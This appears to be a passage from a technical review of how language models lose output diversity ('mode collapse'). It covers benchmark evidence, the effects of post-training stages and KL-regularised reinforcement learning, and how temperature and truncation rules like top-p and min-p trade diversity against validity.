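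To remove the effect of repeated runs, Parikh also gave each model one vote per category, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full data on people. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. Of the models' votes, 92% matched an answer from at least one person, so the models' answers mostly fell within the human range but covered little of it.

For longer answers, *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) compared repeated draws from one model with answers from different people. Azad and Baten drew 50 outputs per prompt from each of three models at temperature 1. The tasks were very short stories, slogans for a new smartphone, and unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a key. The human answers were 87 stories from Reddit, slogans from 95 people, and unusual uses from 109 people.

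Their diversity ratio is

(1 − average similarity of two model outputs) / (1 − average similarity of two human outputs).

A ratio of 1 means that draws from the model are as varied as answers from different people, and a ratio of 0 means that the draws are all the same. Azad and Baten computed the ratio using several definitions of sameness.

| Task and definition of sameness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
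|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans, by embedding | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Stories, by embedding of the full text | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Stories, by embedding of a one-sentence plot summary | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Uses, by embedding | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Uses, by whether the idea is the same | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

All the ratios are below 1, but no model is the most repetitive in every task. GPT-5.4 is by far the most repetitive on slogans, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most repetitive on uses. The gap for stories narrows when plots are compared instead of full texts, so the stories are alike partly because of their prose.

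The ratio of 0.72 in the last row understates how much Claude repeats itself. When two uses either match or don't, average similarity is the probability that two draws match. Even if people's answers never matched, a ratio of 0.72 would mean that Claude's draws match more than a quarter of the time, which is more often than if it chose evenly among four uses. The ratio is still fairly high because most pairs count as completely different for both Claude and people.

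The human baseline may also be somewhat too varied. The people writing slogans had three minutes to write as many as they could, and those listing uses gave up to six per object, while the models had to give exactly one answer. Azad and Baten picked one answer at random from each person they sampled, and a person's fourth idea is probably less obvious than the first.

### NoveltyBench

Zhang and colleagues apply their definition based on use to a wide range of prompts. They wrote 100 prompts themselves and took another 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. To judge sameness automatically, they labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100 pairs, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. (An appendix gives 71%. With only 100 pairs, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points in either direction.)

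The score for each prompt is the number of classes among ten outputs sampled at temperature 1. The classifier takes the outputs one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing class. The output joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does.

Classifier errors push the scores closer together. If the classifier were wrong in 20% of comparisons, independently each time, ten copies of the same answer would score about 2 on average, and ten different answers would score between 5 and 6. The actual averages run from 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta. Both are slightly outside that range, so the real errors must be rarer or less independent than assumed here. They probably still narrow the gaps somewhat, so the true differences between models may be larger than the measured ones.

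The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Every Claude, GPT and Gemini model in the comparison produced fewer than three distinct answers in ten. Larger models in a family were often less varied, though there were several exceptions. The score for Google's Gemma 2 fell from 5.66 with 2 billion parameters to 3.25 with 9 billion and 3.03 with 27 billion. Llama scores fell from 6.74 with 1 billion parameters to 2.49 with 70 billion, but the 405-billion model scored 3.20. GPT-4o also scored slightly higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini. The Llama models came from different releases, so they differed in more than size.

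High variety did not always make the outputs more useful. Zhang and colleagues also compute a utility score out of 10, in which a reward model rates each output and repeats score zero. Later outputs count for less, on the assumption that after each one the user has an 80% chance of asking for another. A model that gave a perfect answer and then repeated it nine times would score 2.24. Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, even though it gave more than twice as many distinct answers. The smallest Gemma 2 model scored highest, at 4.63.

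For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Their answers were more varied than eight samples from most of the leading models. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, they gave eight different names, including Oolong and Greg. Three of the five published GPT-4o replies suggest "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist".

Answers can also be too similar without being identical. When prompted to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, GPT-4o gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five rolls of a fair die would all fall within five adjacent numbers only about 1% of the time.

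Zhang and colleagues regard their eight human answers as an approximate lower bound on human variety, because the people who gave them all worked or studied at the same institution. But those people also knew what the benchmark was for, which could have encouraged unusual answers. Zhang and colleagues also note that one person would probably recommend the same car every time, and that the variety comes from asking different people. A group is still the better comparison for best-of-n, because the method needs samples that differ.

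### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

The best-known claim about repetition comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. For each model and prompt, they computed the average embedding similarity among the 50 responses. This average was above 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt pairs. For comparison, they report similarities between 0.1 and 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts.

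They sampled responses at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The top-p setting discards the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold up to a tenth of the probability. They call this "maximally aggressive sampling", but that description doesn't fit well with a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. The responses might have been somewhat more varied without it.

Different models also gave similar responses. The average similarity between two models' responses to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues plotted 25 models' responses to a prompt asking for a metaphor about time in two dimensions and described two clusters, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

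*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, from September 2026, disputes both the baseline and the clusters. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, a language and a conversational style even if their ideas differ, so the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts is a very easy baseline to exceed. A harder baseline is the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

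The re-analysis measured this on responses from 43 of the original models. When a clustering algorithm grouped the responses by idea, the median similarity between responses with different ideas was 0.72, and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. When Claude Fable 5 read the texts and grouped them by idea, the median was 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 can therefore share an idea or have different ones, such as a river and a thief.

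Some repetition remains after this correction. About 61% of the pairs in the original paper exceed a similarity of 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. This ratio is rough because the 61% appears to count prompts by their average similarity, whereas the baseline counts individual pairs. The 61% also comes from runs with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, but the figure for ordinary sampling is at least as high.

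The new baseline uses only model responses, so any writing style that models share raises the similarity even between different ideas. Human answers to the same prompts would help, but no matched set exists. A small pilot for the re-analysis collected crowdsourced answers, but most of them seemed to come from language models.

Azad and Baten do have human answers to their own prompts. Two people's slogans had an average cosine similarity of about 0.19, compared with about 0.85 for two slogans from GPT-5.4. This supports the view that models repeat themselves more than people do, but it is little help in setting a baseline for the Hivemind prompts. Azad and Baten used different prompts and a different embedding model, and a cosine of 0.7 from one embedding model may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

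### One river and many small streams

The evidence for two clusters of time metaphors is weaker. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a two-dimensional chart loses much of the variation. In the re-analysis, 15 newer models each wrote 50 metaphors about time and 50 about each of 11 other topics, and two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings all found more than two clusters for every topic.

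Claude Fable 5 also labelled the images in the 750 time metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. In the responses from the 43 original models, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets have one dominant image and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics, so this example favours the claim that models repeat themselves.

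The percentages for the newer models add up to more than 100 because 132 of the responses offered several metaphors. Five of the 15 models produced most of these responses, which account for much of the tail, since 26 of the 37 images appeared only in them. Among the 617 responses with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of images was 1.86. The labels pool all 15 models, so they can't be used to determine whether each model has a tail of its own.

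Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026 but kept the finding that average similarity exceeds 0.8 in 79% of cases. A caption now describes the time metaphors as "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", although the main text still refers to two visual clusters. Another caption now describes the comparison with unrelated prompts as "not a matched baseline". They also softened their conclusion about remedies, from writing that more general solutions "are needed at the model training level" to presenting training as one part of the solution alongside changes to sampling.

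*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are becoming more alike by comparing models from different companies that came out at around the same time. The models, released between March 2023 and July 2026, answered the same 100 chat prompts and listed unusual uses for ten objects. The average cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the chat prompts. On the uses task it fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, but a shared list format could account for some of that change because each model's whole list was treated as one text.

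Each model answered each prompt only once, so these distances measure agreement between models, not how much each model repeats itself. Parikh's results for one-word answers are more mixed. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, but several of the newest Claude models became less conventional. Parikh found no clear overall trend when comparing models of similar size.

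### What a dominant answer leaves for the other draws

Suppose a model asked for a metaphor for time has an 85% probability of choosing a river. About 150 of 1,000 draws would then use other images, similar to the 100 or so draws that didn't give the most likely answer in the earlier made-up example.

The number of different images in the other 150 draws depends on how the model divides the remaining 15%. An even split among ten images will almost certainly produce all ten, while an even split among 1,000 will produce about 139 different ones.

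The one-word answers suggest a less favourable possibility, because models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the next one. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison. If one image likewise made up 91% of the responses that don't use the river, only about 14 of the 1,000 draws would use anything other than the two most common images.

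As in that example, these cases are hard to distinguish from a small batch. The expected number of distinct images in ten draws is 2.4 with ten minor images, 2.5 with 1,000, and 1.9 with a strong runner-up. All three are within the range of NoveltyBench scores for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so those scores are very weak evidence of what a thousand draws would produce.

Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of the 828 model answers in Parikh's pool. A sample of 1,000 answers from the pool would have a 97% chance of including at least one orange. By the formula for equivalent draws, with people in place of the base model, asking about 24 people would give the same chance. But the pool combines answers from 105 models, and all three oranges may have come from the same one. In that case, 1,000 draws from any other model might contain none.

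## Where post-training removes variety, and how much of it was error

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early account of the problem, attributed it to the wrong training method. In it, the pseudonymous researcher Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with the post-trained text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the post-trained model replied that there is no one answer, in nearly the same words every time, even at temperature 1. It often put more than 99% of its probability on a single token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. Janus took the name "mode collapse" from a similar fault in an older kind of generative model.

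The post's original title attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's ratings supplies the reward. Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, changed the title and apologised. Janus had discussed the model with dozens of people for months, and none had objected. OpenAI described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given top marks, according to comments under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a separate correction. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models.

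This does not entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told one commenter that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have acquired their tendencies by imitating their outputs. Researchers need every intermediate version of a model to separate the effects of the training stages, and they have these for Olmo 3.

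### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, follows the 7-billion-parameter model through three lines of post-training. In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions written by other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with about 2.2 million examples, which came from more sources and didn't include the reasoning. Both lines then went through preference training and RLVR. The third line, RL-Zero, consists of six models whose only post-training was reinforcement learning.

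The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and questions about values. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs at temperature 0.6 and kept only the final answers, without any reasoning. Their main measure is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two answers. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

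| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining | 38 | 34 |

The figure of −38 for Instruct is a net change. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, which retained 38% of the base model's variety, and further fine-tuning on broader data raised that to 62%. Fine-tuning therefore restored some of the variety it had removed in the Think line. Preference training removed more variety in the Instruct line than in the Think line, perhaps because the Instruct model had more variety remaining.

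The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but they also changed less in other ways. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they were right on the first try 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Training that has little effect on a model's accuracy on a task may also have little effect on its variety, so the 93% average may not show that reinforcement learning generally preserves variety. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, far more than its average of 5% across all tasks.

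The Vendi score measures the effective number of dissimilar outputs, here out of a possible 16. Its average fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and for stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Variety in wording held steady or rose. Think's score for distinct phrases in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The phrase score pools all 16 stories, so a base model that repeats itself within a story also scores low, and some of the rise may just reflect better prose.

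Answers with similar embeddings can also disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety as measured by embedding distance, yet a contradiction classifier still found more contradiction than agreement among its answers. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or incoherence.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the collapse, by starting each Think reply with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by between 8% and 32% on six tasks with checkable answers, but variety did not return. Stories became slightly more varied, by 0.046 in embedding distance, which is small compared with the variety they had lost. So the collapse is in the model's weights and does not depend on writing out the reasoning. The researchers also conclude that changes at inference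 cannot fix it, but suppressing the reasoning is only one such change.

### Errors removed and correct answers narrowed

A base model that gets half its answers wrong has a lot of unwanted variety. To separate this from useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues measure the average distance among all 16 outputs and among only the correct ones, on tasks with checkable answers. They divide the drop in the second average by the drop in the first to get the share of the loss that they count as genuine narrowing. For example, if the average distance falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all outputs and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones, half of the loss counts as genuine.

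| Task | A correct answer | Genuine narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | follows instructions about format | 83% |
| Three mathematics sets | reaches the right result | 57–64% |
| MBPP | passes tests of a short program | 38% |
| HumanEval | passes tests of a short program | under 10% |

This pattern arises partly because the checks restrict content to different degrees. A reply can follow IFEval's instructions with almost any content, so post-training has few errors to remove and a wide range of content to narrow. In mathematics, correct outputs share a result and differ only in the explanation. Losing alternative explanations matters to a teacher but hardly to someone who only needs the number.

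The HumanEval figure depends on the measure. Think's correct programs on HumanEval were much alike when compared by embeddings designed for code or by program structure. The text contrasts Think's structural score of 0.53 there with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP, a different set of problems, so it is hard to say how much structural variety was lost. The split may also compare unlike problems, because a problem counts towards the second average only if at least two outputs are correct, and a weak model meets that condition mainly on easy problems.

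With 16 votes per problem on GSM8K, majority voting improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by 0.4%. But Think was already right 93% of the time, so it could not have gained more than about seven points. Even with voting, the base model reached only about 80% at best.

A comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 7% for Think and 15% for the RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were twice as varied. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to that variety. Variety among correct solutions can't be the direct cause, since two different derivations of the same result are two votes for the same answer. More likely, the RL-Zero model's errors were also more scattered, which lets the right answer win with fewer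 votes.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) judge post-training more favourably because they count variety only among outputs of adequate quality. They wrote 108 programming prompts that specify the input of a function but leave open what it should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input and returned something, and they counted two valid programs as the same if all their results matched.

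By this measure, post-trained Llama models were more varied than their base models, and models with preference training or reinforcement learning were more varied than those with supervised fine-tuning alone. But among valid programs only, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the models with supervised fine-tuning alone. They scored higher overall because many more of their programs worked. The published formula also counts a working and a broken program as a different pair, so a model that always wrote the same program but broke it half the time would score 0.5 out of 1. On 100 story prompts, with a language model judging both quality and similarity, preference-tuned models again scored higher.

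This advantage may not last as the number of draws grows. Suppose 10% of a base model's programs are valid, spread evenly over 1,000 types, while 90% of a post-trained model's programs are valid, spread evenly over 100 types.

| Draws | Valid types found, base | Valid types found, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 632 | 100 |

At 32 draws the post-trained model is far ahead, but it falls behind past a thousand. More draws can make up for a high error rate but not for types that the model no longer produces. Shypula and colleagues call for tests of whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

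### Imitation of narrow data

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers, so a model that learns them well also learns how varied they are. If two related models wrote all the examples, the fine-tuned model should resemble them. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of variety by training on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics equally. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories about fewer topics.

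Imitation can also restore variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, had four small instruction-tuned models answer survey questions as people from particular demographic groups. For three of the models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers. After training on roughly 3,000 real answers, all four were typically within 10% of the human rate on three different surveys. When the same models wrote programs, two started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level. A small amount of data could make things worse at first. For example, one model that had been close to the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate early in training before recovering.

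Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model's matching probability differs from that of its training data by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. A model that closely imitates varied data must therefore produce varied output. But rare answers barely affect the matching probability, so a model can repeat itself as often as people do and still almost never give their rare answers.

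The imitation account may also explain why the loss of variety tends to grow with model size. NoveltyBench found that larger post-trained models often give fewer distinct answers, and Springer and colleagues later tested the matching base models too. They had Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion) write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the researchers used the average entropy of the labels to measure variety. As model size increased, stories became more varied for base models but less varied for instruction-tuned models.

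Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely and so copy more of its narrowness. In their own training runs, models that fit the data better produced less variety, and so did models trained on more examples. The effect of size was less clear in those runs. Entropy fell by 1.38 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1.83 for one with 1 billion and 1.68 for one with 2.5 billion. Supervised fine-tuning is also not the only difference between the public Qwen and Llama models and their base models.

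The loss of variety is largely avoidable, at least for stories. Springer and colleagues trained models from scratch on documents with short tags for features such as topic and location, so that the models learned to write tags before text. During fine-tuning, they left the models' choice of tags almost unchanged and trained only the text that follows. This closed about 85% of the diversity gap between the fine-tuned and base versions of the largest model, with little change on standard benchmarks. The method requires tags during pretraining, since adding them only during fine-tuning recovered much less variety.

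Shypula and colleagues found instead that variety among valid programs and good stories increased modestly with model size. Springer and colleagues did not screen stories for quality when measuring entropy, so the two results are compatible if larger models repeat themselves more but also produce fewer failures.

### The concentrated optimum

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty to stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Training then maximises

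average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the distribution of the model in training, π₀ is that of the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One might expect the penalty to protect variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the best possible solution is itself concentrated, so a perfect training algorithm would still lose variety.

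The best solution gives each output y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for R(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is fixed, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also shows.

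For two outputs a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp[(R(a) − R(b))/β].

Suppose a familiar correct answer starts with probability 0.2, an unusual correct answer starts with 0.002, and errors make up the rest. A verifier gives both correct answers a reward of 1 and errors a reward of 0. The probabilities of the two correct answers stay in a ratio of 100 to 1. With a small β, the probability of an error falls to nearly zero, and the probabilities of the correct answers rise to about 0.99 and 0.0099.

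GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, because nearly all the probability is on one answer and lowering β doesn't make the unusual one more likely relative to it. But the unusual answer is now almost five times as likely as before, so 1,000 draws find it as reliably as nearly 5,000 draws from the starting model. All of the lost variety was error, so with equal rewards the formula can't account for any narrowing among correct answers.

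Unequal rewards change this. With β = 0.001, a low setting that GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example, a reward advantage of 0.01 for the familiar answer multiplies its lead by e^10, or about 22,000. The unusual answer's probability falls to about one in 2.2 million, and 1,000 draws are worth about a quarter of one draw from the starting model. Reward models rarely give two different outputs exactly the same score, so this case fits RLHF better than RLVR.

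*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that, at the optimum, every output that started with some probability keeps some, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee has little practical value when β is small. With β = 0.001, if one output's reward is 1 lower than another's, its odds relative to the other shrink by a factor of e^1000, or about 2 × 10^434.

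The formula also doesn't cover Olmo 3, whose reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Without one, every way of dividing the probability among correct answers earns the same average reward, so the final division depends on the course of training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only opposes.

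A simplified calculation illustrates how equal rewards can still lead to unequal treatment. Let the model have one adjustable score per answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Ordinary gradient ascent then changes each score at a rate of

p × (R − average reward),

where p is the answer's current probability. Both correct answers earn the same reward, but the familiar one has a larger p and pulls further ahead for as long as any errors remain. In the example, with all errors treated as one type, the unusual answer's probability drops from 0.002 to about 0.0005 by the time errors are down to 1%. This is narrowing among correct answers, and the verifier never preferred one to the other. A real language model shares its parameters among all answers, so the size of the effect could be very different.

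GX-Chen and colleagues protect unusual answers by raising the reward of good outputs that the starting model rarely produces, just enough that all good outputs have equal probability at the optimum. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, this increased variety without reducing quality. They also find that swapping π and π₀ in the penalty, which gives the forward KL divergence that Karouzos and colleagues recommend, does not guarantee a varied optimum.

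### Raters' taste for the typical

Human ratings are a likely source of unequal rewards. Skobelev and colleagues summarise evidence from J. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, that people prefer the responses a base model finds more probable, even between responses that are equally correct. Suppose each output's reward includes a bonus of α × ln π₀(y) for being typical. Inserting this into the formula for the optimum gives

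π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

If α equals β, the starting probabilities are squared, so a 100 to 1 ratio between two equally good outputs becomes 10,000 to 1. More ratings don't help, because the reward model would be reproducing the raters' real preferences. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimisation, which Olmo 3 uses for preference training, because it aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model.

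Standard methods also score each output separately, so the hundredth copy of a good joke gets the same score as the first. This is often what developers want. If a model thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, answering "probably" every time is more useful than answering "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) reports that stories converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening even after training designed to preserve variety. Its preliminary diagnosis is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. The usual diversity scores, which compare wording or embeddings, can miss this convergence.

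### Convergence in base models

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that post-training mostly brings out preferences the base model already has. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still developed a favourite image for every topic except hope, where its choices were more varied.

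Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model wrote after training. With the sixth most common image, the share was 1% to 12%. When the added metaphor compared the topic to food, such as time to a sandwich, the model did not learn the image at all, and 48% of its metaphors for time were still rivers. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich image after five to seven repetitions, and commercial fine-tuning sets are thousands of times larger than theirs.

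In the most striking result, a short prefix reduced variety without any training. A base model completed "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" with a wide range of images, from rubber bands to worms. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, 87% of Llama's completions used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. Time was again an extreme case. For the other four topics, the most common image appeared in between 16% and 56% of completions.

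These base models may have learned some of this convergence from instruction data. Olmo 3's pretraining included some, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 converges so easily because it was trained on similar text. The most common image sometimes changed between the base model, their fine-tuned version and Meta's instruction-tuned model, so post-training does more than expose a fixed preference.

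Any measure of what post-training removes therefore depends on how the base model is prompted. With the plain prompt, Llama's base model looks far more varied than an assistant. After four friendly words, it gives images other than a river only 13% of the time, and if that distribution were the baseline, much less of the repetition would appear to come from post-training.

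## What raising the temperature recovers

Few users can retrain a model, but many can change how the software picks each token. The usual control is the temperature T. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 the software always takes the top one. Higher temperatures narrow the gaps. A token that is 10,000 times as likely as another at T = 1 is only 100 times as likely at T = 2.

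Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. Raising it makes every lower-ranked token more likely relative to the top one, whether that token begins a good answer or a typo, because the formula doesn't account for what a token means.

Suppose that at some step, eleven tokens would lead to a valid answer. One has a probability of 0.98 and the other ten have 0.001 each. Another 10,000 tokens would lead to nonsense and have a probability of one in a million each.

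| Temperature | Favourite | Ten valid alternatives | 10,000 invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 94.8% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 1.5 | 47.3% | 4.8% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 2.8% | 88.4% |

Raising the temperature at first makes the alternatives more probable. But the invalid tokens start with lower probabilities, so theirs grow proportionally faster, and there are a thousand times as many of them. By T = 2, some of the probability the alternatives gained has shifted to the invalid tokens.

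The chance of sampling at least one invalid token grows with the length of the output. If ten steps in a row had the same token probabilities as this one, an output would avoid all invalid tokens 90% of the time at T = 1, 71% at T = 1.1 and 0.15% at T = 1.5.

Suppose an answer needs one particular alternative at the first step and any valid token at each later step. Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5 makes the alternative 4.8 times as likely, but each later step nearly halves the chance that the answer stays valid. With three later steps, 1,000 draws at T = 1.5 are equivalent to about 700 at T = 1. With ten, they are equivalent to about 8. At T = 1.1 the alternative is only 1.8 times as likely as at T = 1, but the gain lasts for 24 later steps. In real text, many steps have far less than 1% of their probability on invalid tokens, so the loss per step is often smaller than in this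 example.

### Cutting off the tail

Several rules are meant to remove the invalid tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

In the example, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the favourite at T = 1, but lets in almost 8,900 of the invalid tokens at T = 2. Min-p with a fraction of 0.01 keeps exactly the eleven valid tokens at T = 2 and gives the alternatives 24% of the probability. With a fraction of 0.1, it removes the alternatives too. A user who doesn't know where the valid tokens end can't tell which fraction to choose, and the right one may change at the next step.

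Banayeeanzade and colleagues ask whether any rule of this kind could work well. They define validity as the total probability a model gives to valid outputs, and diversity as the effective number of valid outputs, by the entropy formula, divided by the number of valid outputs that exist. A model that always answers "Ohio" when asked for a US state has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 1/50. This definition of diversity treats all valid outputs as equally desirable, which suits picking a random state better than writing a story.

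They distinguish two faults in a model's token probabilities. The order is wrong if an invalid token ranks above a valid one, and the shape is wrong if a token's probability is out of proportion to the number of valid outputs it leads to. In the worked example, the order is perfect but the shape is very bad.

To test the order, they had the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 write very short stories. They forced each candidate token in turn, let the model finish the text with its most likely tokens, and had a language model grade the result. After the word "In", the token ranked 507th formed "Inebriated", and the story got full marks. The token ranked 508th was a Chinese word, and its story got 5 out of 10. The story with "cartoons", ranked 42,273rd, also got full marks. A cutoff low enough to include "cartoons" would also let in a lot of nonsense.

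The judge matched human labels only 81% of the time on a sample of 100 texts. Labelling errors scattered through the ranking would make even a well-ordered list look mixed, so the measured disorder is probably somewhat exaggerated. Among the 14 models studied, larger ones ordered their tokens only slightly better.

The researchers used an oracle experiment to estimate how much diversity is lost to the disorder. They sampled the first two tokens of each output evenly from tokens already labelled valid, then let the model continue normally. The average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40. With ordinary methods, the highest average that kept at least 80% of outputs valid was 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. Sampling without a cutoff also gave 0.25. The reported spread around each average is 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

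The shape was tested on tasks in which every valid answer is known. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, the cutoff rule was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. With a suitable temperature, this rule reached perfect validity and perfect diversity. The model had ranked every valid token above the invalid ones, and the ordinary rules had failed only because they cut off the list in the wrong place. When the task was to generate random digits whose sum met a condition, even the informed rule fell short, so the order of the tokens was wrong too.

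### Losses that multiply

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that small errors in the ranking of continuations compound across steps. A cutoff rule keeps some share of the valid continuations at each step, and the share of valid outputs that can still be generated is the product of those shares. Validity is likewise a product over steps.

Suppose that at each of 20 steps, any cutoff that admits at most 5% invalid tokens has to discard half of the valid continuations. To keep 80% of whole outputs valid, the rule can go over the 5% limit at no more than four steps, since 0.95^5 is already below 0.8. Each of the other 16 steps halves what is reachable, which leaves at most one valid output in 65,536. In general, with m such steps, the reachable share is at most

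exp{ −ρ × [m − ln(1/v)/η] }

if the square bracket is positive. Here v is the required validity, e^(−η) is the precision that a strict step must reach (0.95 in the example), and e^(−ρ) is the largest share of valid continuations that a strict step can keep (0.5).

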